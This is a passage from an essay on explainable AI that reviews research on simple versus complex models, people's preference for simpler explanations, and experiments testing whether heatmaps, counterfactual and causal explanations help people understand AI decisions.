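Rudin also argued that people often assume a conflict between accuracy and readability that doesn't exist, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) look for conditions under which the two don't conflict. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. The set is named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in very different ways.

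A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that 1% of all the complicated models belong to the set, and that our simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. With 526 simple models, the chance that at least one belongs to the set is over 99%. But Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, and they could all be inaccurate. The researchers therefore also prove a result that doesn't assume random sampling. It requires that small changes to a model have only small effects on its error, and that every complicated model has a simple one close to it.

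A developer can't check directly whether the set of good models is large enough, because this depends on cases that haven't happened yet. Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing several very different methods on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, there are probably many good models, and it is worth looking for a simple one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens so often with data about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form can predict, such as losing a job. Suppose a model would be wrong about 10% of applicants, and chance then reverses the outcome for 20% of all applicants. The model will be wrong about 26%, and the variance of its errors roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19. Luck has more influence on which models do well on the training data. Complicated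 models tend to learn these accidents and then do badly on new cases, so a careful analyst switches to a simpler type of model. On 19 data sets, the researchers found that simpler types had a larger share of models that performed nearly as well as the best of their type.

This is a good argument for predicting repayment with a simple model. It doesn't show that a simple surrogate can imitate a complicated model, because a lender's model, unlike repayment, doesn't depend on luck. The model gives the same answer every time someone submits the same form, so wherever the surrogate differs from it, the surrogate is wrong. Equally accurate models can also make different decisions. If a simple model and a complicated one are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, they may disagree about as many as 200. A lender that switches to the simple model can explain its future decisions, but not those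 the complicated model has already made.

The accuracy lost by using a simple model varies a lot across real data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to common and rare outcomes. On five, either a decision tree or a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) scored within 0.05 of the best complicated model. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19. The paper's own model is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features interpretable. It scored within about 0.02 of the best model on six of the seven, but a reader has to understand those learned features, which is harder than reading a short tree.

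Models that add up a curve for each feature also do well. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one kind, explainable boosting machines, as competitive with two popular methods that each combine many decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting numerical quantities, as was symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In the same study, methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. This fits Semenova and colleagues' point that finding the best small model can be so hard that no fast method is known.

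All of this evidence comes from tabular data. Nobody has found a short list of rules that translates a novel as well as a large language model does, so the only explanations available for tasks like that are imperfect.

### Simplified explanations as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that we should judge surrogates as we judge idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but the law helps us understand how the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and volume, because for many purposes the size of the molecules makes very little difference. On this view, a surrogate is not a bad explanation just because it works differently from the original model.

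This seems right, but people who receive a surrogate often don't know when it fails, whereas engineers know roughly when the gas law does, such as when a gas is close to becoming a liquid. Zerilli notes that critics of LIME have questioned how to choose the region in which its explanations apply.

Suppose the lender counts savings only up to 40, so the score is 2 × income plus savings or 40, whichever is lower. An applicant with an income of 25 and savings of 35 scores 85. For forms close to this one, the surrogate "2 × income + savings" is exact. It implies that saving another 15 would raise the score to 100. But the lender would count only 5 of that, so the score would be 90 and the applicant would have saved for nothing. An auditor who only wants to know whether the lender takes savings into account could safely rely on the same surrogate.

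Zerilli defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask only for the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified, if it lets people predict what the system will do. LIME once showed that a model was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. That explanation left out nearly everything about the model, but it was enough to show that the model's reason was bad.

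As further support, Zerilli cites a study of a tool that uses 137 variables to predict reoffending, and says the tool turned out to be predictable from only two, age and number of previous convictions. But the study, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, found that a model using those two variables predicted who would reoffend about as accurately as the tool did. That supports Rudin's proposal to replace the tool. It doesn't show that the two variables predict the tool's scores, which is the claim Zerilli's argument depends on.

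The comparison with people also sets a low standard. Zerilli admits it may be impossible to measure how well people's stated reasons reflect their real motives, and asks only that explanations of AI do no worse. A lender can do much better, because it can run its model on thousands of forms and count how often the explanation predicts the wrong decision.

Zerilli accepts that people need more detail when a brief explanation doesn't predict reliably, or when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody understands. Weld and Bansal suggest letting users ask further questions until they are satisfied. This works if people can tell that something is missing, but the applicant in the savings example has no reason to ask about an upper limit. The lender knows about the limit and can include it from the start: "Each extra thousand of savings adds one point, up to savings of 40."

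## Are simpler explanations more likely to be true, and why do people prefer them?

Simple explanations are easier to use, and many people also think they are more likely to be true. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) recounts that Isaac Newton thought so because he believed that nature avoids superfluous causes. His reason doesn't apply to AI models, because engineers build them with billions of weights whatever nature is like. Two other arguments for the same conclusion rely on probability.

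### Fewer causes, and fewer ways to fit noise

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate the first argument with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each of the three fails independently on 1 flight in 1,000, the wings and engine fail together on only 1 in 1,000,000. If either explanation would make a crash certain, the single failure is 1,000 times as probable.

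Each of these assumptions matters. If damage to the wings disables the engine half the time, the double failure happens on 1 flight in 2,000, and the single failure is only twice as likely. If landing systems fail on only 1 flight in 10 million, the double failure is ten times as likely as the single failure.

The explanations may also fit the evidence unequally well. Johnson and colleagues suppose that witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. A failed landing system would produce both the smoke and the crash with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, whereas the double failure would certainly produce both. To combine this with the earlier odds, we multiply:

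1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The double failure is now ten times as probable as the single one.

The second argument is that a hypothesis with many adjustable parts often does worse on new cases, because it can fit almost any data, including accidents that won't happen again. Suppose eight people with a missed payment apply for a loan, and the lender refuses them all. A simple hypothesis is that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, which predicts this result with certainty. A more flexible one is that the lender refuses some fixed share of such people, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Averaged over all shares, the probability of eight refusals is 1/9. The evidence therefore favours the simple hypothesis by 9 to 1.

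The simple hypothesis does better because it could more easily have been proved false. If the lender approves the ninth applicant with a missed payment, the simple hypothesis is false, but the flexible one could still be true. Statistical measures such as description length work in a similar way. They favor simple hypotheses without assuming that the truth is usually simple, and enough data can outweigh that preference.

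### What the arguments prove about a trained model

The argument about the plane works because failures are rare. Most possible causes of a crash are absent on any given flight, so an explanation with two causes requires two unlikely events. In a trained model, by contrast, most inputs have at least a little influence on the output, because training seldom sets a weight to exactly zero.

Suppose a model has 20 inputs, and each has an independent 80% chance of having influenced a particular decision. The probability that only income influenced it is 0.8 × 0.2¹⁹. The probability that all 20 inputs did is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, which is roughly 275 billion times as high. The 80% is made up, but the explanation with more causes is also more probable for any other figure above 50%.

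The argument about noise is also weaker for a trained model. A lender's model, unlike loan repayment, doesn't depend on luck, so when a simple explanation gets an application form wrong, we can't dismiss the error as a fluke.

We can still be misled by the forms we happen to test. An auditor who runs ten forms through the model and writes an explanation with ten adjustable parts may match all ten decisions and be wrong about the eleventh. A simpler explanation would be a sensible first guess, but the auditor can test more forms. If the complicated explanation then predicts 99% of new decisions and the simple one 90%, the simple one's earlier advantage no longer matters.

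Simplicity is better evidence for an explanation when the explanation involves rare errors in the data. If a lender refuses an applicant who should have scored well above the pass mark, one mistyped figure is a more likely explanation than two, provided that clerks make such mistakes rarely and independently. These arguments can therefore help us find out what went wrong with a form, but they give us little reason to expect a simple account of how the model works.

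### Diagnosing an alien

People might prefer simple explanations because of this reasoning about probability, or for some other reason. To find out, Lombrozo asked students to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Because the diseases were made up, the students couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

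In the first experiment, Lombrozo gave half of the 48 students no information about how common the diseases were and asked them for the most satisfying explanation. Of these students, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome over the combination of the other two diseases. When they explained their choice, 17% mentioned simplicity, 39% said one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and 39% said one disease was more likely than two.

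That last answer is reasonable if all three diseases are equally rare. In the second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied. For example, if 268 aliens have one of them and 280 have the other, and the diseases are independent, we would expect about 100 aliens to have both, twice as many as have Tritchet's syndrome.

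A third experiment, with 108 students, replaced the written numbers with slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative for each disease. The table shows how many students chose the single disease.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Written numbers | Slides of aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

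The students took the numbers into account, but they wanted more evidence for the pair than the numbers justified. Lombrozo estimates that, in the second experiment, they behaved as if the single disease were initially about four times as probable as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Most of them (69%) could do the necessary multiplication when it was presented as a maths problem, but those who could were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

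Students who chose the single disease, Tritchet's syndrome, also tended to remember it as more common than it was. After the slides, students estimated how common each disease was. The true figure for Tritchet's syndrome was about 7%. When the pair was twice as probable, students who chose the single disease estimated 19% on average, compared with 8% for those who chose the pair. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%, though that difference was not statistically significant by itself. Estimates for the other two diseases showed no such gap, so the students who chose Tritchet's syndrome weren't just bad at remembering frequencies.

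This matters if a person later uses what they remember. A loan officer who accepts "fraud" as a simple explanation for several odd features of an application might come to think fraud is more common than the records show, and suspect the next applicant too readily.

In Lombrozo's second experiment, 61% of students chose the single disease when the odds were 2 to 3. In the fourth, when Lombrozo also told students that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share only to 46%, which was not significantly different from 61%. Students seem to have used simplicity as a substitute for a probability they hadn't worked out, and mostly stopped doing so when someone gave them the figure.

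### Counting unexplained causes

In the alien task, the explanation with fewer causes also leaves fewer causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated the number of causes from the number of unexplained causes. In one of their examples, Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and has lost his appetite. Depression could have caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite, or they could have arisen independently.

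| Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes |
|---|---|---|
| Depression caused the insomnia and the loss of appetite | 3 | 1 (depression) |
| The insomnia and the loss of appetite arose independently | 2 | 2 |

Across four experiments with made-up diseases, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, even when it had more causes in total. Evidence that the other explanation was more probable weakened this preference but did not eliminate it. The preference was stronger when the unexplained cause was strongly linked to its effects. The researchers also varied whether people explained the symptoms before or after estimating how common the diseases were, and concluded that committing to a simple but unlikely explanation distorts memory.

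Counting only unexplained causes fits the argument from probability better than counting all causes, because we can only multiply the probabilities of causes that arise independently. Suppose 10% of people have insomnia and 10% have lost their appetite, for independent reasons, so 1% have both. Suppose also that 5% of people have depression, and that it always causes both problems. The explanation that includes depression has three causes (depression, insomnia and appetite loss), but only depression is unexplained, and this explanation is five times as probable as the one with two unexplained causes.

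A refused loan applicant might have the same preference. "You lost your job, so your income and savings both fell" contains more causes than "your income and savings were both low", but it leaves only one thing unexplained. If the lender's form has no question about job loss, however, the model can't show whether the first explanation is true, and someone would have to ask the applicant.

### Forgetting the causes that are absent

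In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo traced part of the preference for simplicity to a specific mistake. Suppose an old museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (A) always cause both problems, worn gears (B) always make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction (C) always makes it skip hours. The three faults are independent and equally common.

We can compare the explanation "A" with the explanation "B and C" in two ways. We can ignore any faults an explanation doesn't mention, so that "A" includes clocks that also have other faults. Or we can count the absence of the other faults as part of each explanation, and compare "A, without B or C" with "B and C, without A". Either explanation would certainly produce both problems, so we only need to compare how common each combination is.

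| How common each fault is | A | B and C | A, without B or C | B and C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

When the faults are rare, A is favoured whether or not we count absences. If we do count them, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. When the faults are common, those odds become 4 to 1 against A, because working parts are now unusual and "A, without B or C" requires two of them. Someone who ignores absences will still favour A, by 5 to 4.

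Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested 982 people in three studies, using explanations that always named the absent faults, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". In the first study, people rated the explanations from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favoured the single fault. The group that judged what had caused a clock's problems gave an average rating of 1.84 when the faults were rare. When the faults were common, the average should have been −1.84, but it was 1.13. Of the 96 people in this group who saw both kinds of case, 43% favoured the single fault every time, and only 14% switched between the two, as they should have.

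The other two studies made absences harder to ignore. In one, a factory has used exactly 4 ounces of oil. Machine A takes 4 ounces, while machines B and C take 2 each. Refilling all three would have used 8 ounces, so it matters that some were not refilled. In this version, 34% of people switched correctly, compared with 16% in a version where the absences did not affect the evidence.

In the last study, each machine was in high-power or low-power mode instead of on or off. Both modes used some electricity, so the explanations no longer involved absences. Each explanation mentioned three machines, so neither was simpler. People's preference reversed almost completely. This is good evidence that they had been overlooking absences, and it counts against the idea that they assume all causes are rare.

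The same distinction suggests that the choices of Lombrozo's original students departed further from the probabilities than the odds above imply, because those odds ignore the chance of not having a disease. If students took "Tritchet's syndrome" to mean that Treda had neither of the other two diseases, the pair in the bottom row of the table was about 290 times as probable as the single disease, because each of those diseases affected more than 80% of aliens. Around 40% of students still chose the single disease.

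People may ignore absences because there are too many of them. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out that if Alice gets a glass of water because she is thirsty, a complete explanation would also have to mention that she wasn't watering a plant, putting out a fire or studying how water bends light. Leaving all this out is efficient, and it usually does no harm when causes are rare.

Simple explanations of AI decisions can do harm. "Your savings counted against you" is probably true of most refused applicants with low savings, even if many other inputs also counted. It is more likely to be true than "your savings and your postcode counted against you", but only because it claims less. An applicant may reasonably take the shorter explanation to mean that nothing else counted, which is a much stronger claim and is false for most models. A lender can prevent this by adding "along with other information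 on your form".

### Is it really about probability?

People seem to value simplicity as more than a clue to probability, because they still prefer simpler explanations after we account for the probabilities they have in mind. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to rate two explanations of an alien's symptoms on 100-point scales. The same people estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was, and how likely it was to produce the symptoms. The simple explanation scored about 36 points higher, and about 27 points higher after adjusting for these estimates. The gap was much the same whether people rated how probable an explanation was or how satisfying.

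In a second study, the researchers supplied the estimates. Simplicity then had a smaller effect on ratings of probability, which suggests that people rely on it partly to avoid a difficult calculation. Its effect on how satisfying people found an explanation hardly changed, so probability can't fully explain why people prefer simpler explanations.

Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman of the University of Waterloo have proposed that people like simple explanations because they like efficiency. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments, in which 2,820 people learned about a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome. Some judged which was the more appealing explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was the more appealing way to bring it about. In both kinds of judgment, people preferred the simple option when they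 had no statistics about the causes, but the preference often weakened and even reversed when they were given statistics on how reliable or widespread the causes were.

The researchers quoted in Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* reason that the goal of an explanation is to describe what caused an outcome, and that it is more efficient to do this with fewer causes. If they are right, people prefer simple explanations partly because they are efficient, which is not evidence that they are true.

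The parallel between the two judgments doesn't prove that efficiency explains both. People might also prefer simple methods because they think a method with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail, which would again be a judgment about probability. The effect of the statistics is consistent with either explanation.

### When people want more causes

People don't always favour the simpler explanation. Johnson and colleagues argue that people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation was before the evidence came in, and complexity to judge how well it fits the evidence. The researchers described elves with two symptoms that either one disease or a pair of diseases could cause, and participants answered questions on a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair). Participants averaged −2.19 when asked which kind of elf they were more likely to come across, and 1.41 when asked which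 kind was more likely to develop both symptoms.

The second answer can be right, since two diseases may offer more ways to get ill, but the elf problem included no numbers to support either answer. In an earlier study of trend lines, people thought more complicated curves fitted the data more closely even when they didn't.

How strongly people preferred a single cause depended on the situation. When diseases always caused their symptoms, people strongly preferred the single disease (−3.81). When diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time, the preference was weaker (−2.48 to −3.00), although Johnson and colleagues had chosen the numbers so that both explanations fitted equally well. The preference was also weaker for social events, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, than for physical ones, such as disturbances in ultraviolet waves. On average, people still preferred the single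 cause in all these conditions.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found the opposite for fit. People rated the single disease as more likely to produce the symptoms. A follow-up study reproduced both results, and the researchers suspect that the stories' wording led people to make different assumptions about whether the causes were independent.

Other studies have found that people prefer complex explanations. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations from places such as Wikipedia and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. Even there, longer explanations and those with more causal mechanisms got higher ratings. Liquin and Lombrozo asked people to judge for themselves how simple or complex an explanation was. According to *Inside Ockham's Razor*, studies of this kind have most often found that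 people prefer complexity.

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) try to reconcile these findings. In four studies, they found that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If that holds for AI, people may distrust even an accurate one-line explanation of a decision they believe was complicated.

The studies also ask people to do different things. Treda's competing diagnoses explain exactly the same symptoms, and choosing two diseases over one doesn't help the doctor understand either symptom better. A longer answer on Reddit usually adds to a shorter one, for example by describing how a cause produces its effect. Someone could consistently prefer one disease to two and also want to know how that disease causes purple spots.

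Most choices about explaining an AI decision are about how much detail to include. A list of three inputs is usually a shortened version of a list of ten, rather than a competing theory of what the model did. The alien experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much detail an applicant would want.

### How much should an AI system explain?

Blom and colleagues studied this question with Consensus, an AI system that uses logical rules to detect events such as illegal fishing. Consensus records every step in its reasoning, so the researchers could start from a complete explanation and remove one kind of information at a time: repetition and trivial logical steps, the general rules that connect facts to a conclusion, or background facts. The system had used all of this information in its reasoning.

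One of their examples is a prediction of a blizzard in Alaska. The shorter version just lists four conditions that forecasters expect there: cold ground, humid air, strong winds and heavy snow. The full version repeats each forecast as a separate conclusion and then combines them one by one. It includes a footnote with the rule that a blizzard is likely when all four conditions are present.

The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person compared six pairs of explanations and rated each explanation on seven-point scales for how understandable, detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy it was. The table gives the average satisfaction ratings.

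| What the shorter version left out | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and trivial steps | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Rules | 5.09 | 5.74 |
| Rules (neither version had the background facts) | 4.90 | 6.23 |
| Background facts | 5.77 | 5.71 |
| Background facts (neither version had the rules) | 5.05 | 5.83 |

People usually rated the longer explanation higher, but they found the fullest version no more satisfying or trustworthy than the one without the repetition. The rules made the most consistent difference. One participant found an explanation of fog without the rules "disjointed" because it listed conditions without including what they led to. Blom and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence (how well the causes fit together) matter more than the number of causes.

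Background facts helped only in some cases. An explanation of a heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which participants dismissed as common sense. An explanation of thunderstorm asthma included the humidity, and one participant said this made it clear why lightning and pollen could cause an attack. Each row of the table is based on only two scenarios, so some differences between rows may come from the scenarios themselves.

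Five people with a defence background saw the maritime examples and reacted similarly. One valued the rule defining "illegal fishing activities" and was surprised that these activities need not involve fish.

These are ratings of explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Consensus's reasoning steps are also explicit, which makes the rules easy to find. For a neural network, someone would first have to find a rule that accurately describes its behaviour.

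The lender in our example already has such a rule. If it followed these findings, it would tell the applicant that it doubles income, adds savings and requires a total of 100, and that the applicant's total was 90. It would not add that 90 is less than 100.

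## Do these explanations help people understand what an AI does?

People can rate an explanation highly and still learn nothing from it. Researchers mostly use one of three measures to test whether an explanation has taught someone how an AI system works. They ask people to predict the AI's output for new cases (forward simulation), to state the rule they think the AI follows, or to rate their own understanding. These measures often give conflicting results, so whether an explanation appears to help depends partly on which one researchers use.

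### Predicting, stating the rule and feeling sure

Forward simulation is easy to score, because researchers can compare each prediction with the AI's decision. But someone can predict well with the wrong rule. Suppose a person studies our lender, which approves an application if 2 × income + savings reaches 100, with amounts in thousands. If every applicant they see has savings of 0.5 × income + 15, the lender approves exactly those with an income of at least 34. Someone who concludes that the lender looks only at income will correctly predict the decision for every new applicant of this kind. But they will wrongly say that a gift of 10 can't help an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 30, when it would raise that applicant's total from 90 to 100.

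Researchers can expose this mistake by asking what would happen if one input changed, but people find such questions harder. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted a system's recommendation faster and more accurately than they judged whether a changed input would alter it.

Asking people to state the rule would expose the mistake too. But people can often do something without being able to say how, and researchers have to decide whether a vague answer counts as correct.

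Asking people how well they understand an AI is the quickest way to measure their understanding, but the least direct. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how everyday things work, and they may do the same with AI. Warren and colleagues describe a test of an app that advised on insulin doses. People who received one kind of explanation reported a better understanding of the app than people who received none, but they were no better at predicting its advice. Counterfactual explanations had the opposite effect in a study by Wang and Yin, improving people's predictions without reliably raising their confidence or trust (cited in Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*).

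### How accurate does a heatmap have to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all three measures in one experiment. Researchers often compare explanation methods by how faithful they are, assuming that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding. Earlier tests of this assumption mostly used pictures, where people can recognise a bird whatever the explanation highlights. Baer and colleagues used wiggly lines instead, so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

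Each line had 200 points and mostly wandered at random. One stretch of 30 points also contained either a peak, which put the line in Class A, or a valley, which put it in Class B. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the important one by eye. A heatmap that looked like a feature attribution marked its position. The researchers stipulated that the "AI" classified each line by this peak or valley instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

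The researchers randomly divided 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, into four groups. One group's heatmaps marked the right stretch. For the other three groups, they slid the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. Everyone predicted the class of 20 lines, learning the answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guesses would be right half the time.

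| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions without feedback | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It was also 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% than at 100%, but this result was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the slightly wrong heatmaps may have been about as good as the perfect ones or much worse.

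Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. Performance did not clearly drop between the 70% and 55% groups, but this is weak evidence for a threshold because people in the 70% group were already close to guessing and could not do much worse. The two drops above 70% were about the same size, which would fit a steady decline just as well.

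Scores within the group that had perfect heatmaps were split, which the averages don't show. Of its 51 members, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while most of the others scored near chance. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right about once in 170 attempts. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. One likely reason is that the heatmap showed them only where to look, so they still had to work out that a peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the line underneath.

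Some people predicted well without naming the right rule. Of the 23 good predictors with perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. The 11 who didn't name the rule may have learned to match shapes to classes without grasping it, or had trouble putting an abstract pattern into words. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who named the rule got fewer than 16 lines right. A brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct, so some of them may not have fully understood the rule.

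People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share was 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, even though both groups could barely predict the AI. In the group with perfect heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore get little warning that an explanation was misleading people.

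Baer and colleagues tested attribution-style explanations, not causal explanations as such. The heatmap located the cause of the classification, but it didn't show how the class would change if the cause changed, which James Woodward's account requires of an explanation. A sentence such as "If this peak had been a valley, the AI would have chosen Class B" would have given people the information that many of them failed to work out, but Baer and colleagues didn't test one. They also had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether a heatmap that is 55% correct is worse than no explanation.

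### "Because" and "if"

Other experiments compare two ways of wording a cause. Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to test SafeLimit, an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full. People judged 40 cases and saw the app's result after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

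The table gives accuracy over both sets of cases. Satisfaction and trust are totals from several five-point questions.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between the counterfactual group and the control group, and it amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40. The "because" group predicted about as well as the counterfactual group but was significantly less satisfied and less trusting.

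By Woodward's standard, the counterfactual is also a causal explanation, and the better one, so the ratings don't show that people dislike causal explanations. The "because" sentence identifies a number already on the screen without giving one that would have been low enough. Warren and colleagues suggest that this lack of new information explains its low ratings. A fairer comparison would use a sentence such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units and someone like him can drink only 3."

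People's accuracy depended more on the type of input than on the wording of the explanation. With practice, they got better at judging cases by gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each. They didn't improve on units, weight or drinking time, whichever explanation they had read.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, removed the numbers from the explanations. One group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and another that she was under the limit because she drank few. They also created an unfamiliar version of the task, in which an app called ChemSafe applied the same formula to the safety of chemicals, with technical names for the inputs. People rated the explanations of 16 cases and then judged 16 new ones. In the table, accuracy means agreement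 with the app.

| Experiment | People | Task | The app's verdicts | More helpful wording | More accurate wording | Accuracy: alcohol, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app's verdict | Right | Counterfactual | No difference | 66%, 56% |
| 2 | 173 | Make one's own decision | Right | No significant difference | Counterfactual | 63%, 57% |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app's verdict | Wrong | No difference | No difference | 42%, 52% |
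| 3b | 186 | Make one's own decision | Wrong | No significant difference | No difference | 43%, 53% |

In the second experiment, people imagined that each case described themselves and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Counterfactuals led to better decisions overall, but they did better by more than five percentage points on only eight of the 16 cases, and worse by more than five on six. They helped more when the app's verdict was "under the limit" or "safe", while "because" explanations helped more when the verdict was bad. Both times, the more helpful sentence mentioned the bad outcome. Celar and Byrne think that such sentences may engage people more, so mentioning danger could matter more than whether the explanation uses "if" or "because".

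In the last two experiments, the app always gave the wrong verdict and an explanation consistent with it, such as that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. After seeing 16 of these verdicts and explanations, people correctly predicted only 42% of the alcohol app's verdicts, which is worse than guessing. They apparently still expected the app to be right about new drinkers.

Prior knowledge is a problem for forward simulation in any familiar setting. Much of the 66% accuracy in the first experiment may reflect what people already knew about alcohol rather than what they learned about the app. With the chemicals, which people knew little about, 16 correct explanations raised accuracy to only 56%, and their wording made no difference.

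A small pilot study looked at format as well as wording. Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, asked 120 people to imagine that a laundry robot had folded a shirt that was inside out. One group saw a causal explanation, that the robot hadn't seen a label in the collar and so couldn't tell. A second saw a contrastive one, that the person's other shirts have a label there and this one doesn't. A third saw an explanation that used earlier shirts as examples. Each group saw its explanation as text, as icons and as a chart, and chose the best of the three. (The published counts add up to 122.)

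| Explanation | Chose text | Chose icons | Chose chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Causal | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Examples | 21 | 11 | 9 |

Each row of the pilot's results shows only which format that group liked best, and all three groups chose text most often. Nobody compared a causal explanation with a contrastive one, so the pilot can't support Carloni and colleagues' summary that people preferred causal explanations to the others in chart form and liked them least as text. The 13 votes for the causal chart could mean that the chart was good or that the causal text was clumsy.

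### Working out what a player is trying to do

A single sentence contains little information about causes. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested explanations that follow a chain of causes. Their AI learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. They drew a causal graph of how actions affect nine features of the game, and software estimated the graph's equations while the AI trained.

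If someone asks why the AI built a supply depot instead of barracks, the software traces each action's effects through the graph to the rewards and compares the two chains. It then generates the answer that the AI needs more supply depots and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It leaves out the middle of long chains to keep answers short.

The 120 participants, in four equal groups, watched clips of the AI playing. Those in the explanation groups could ask it "why" and "why not" questions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the AI would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

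| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
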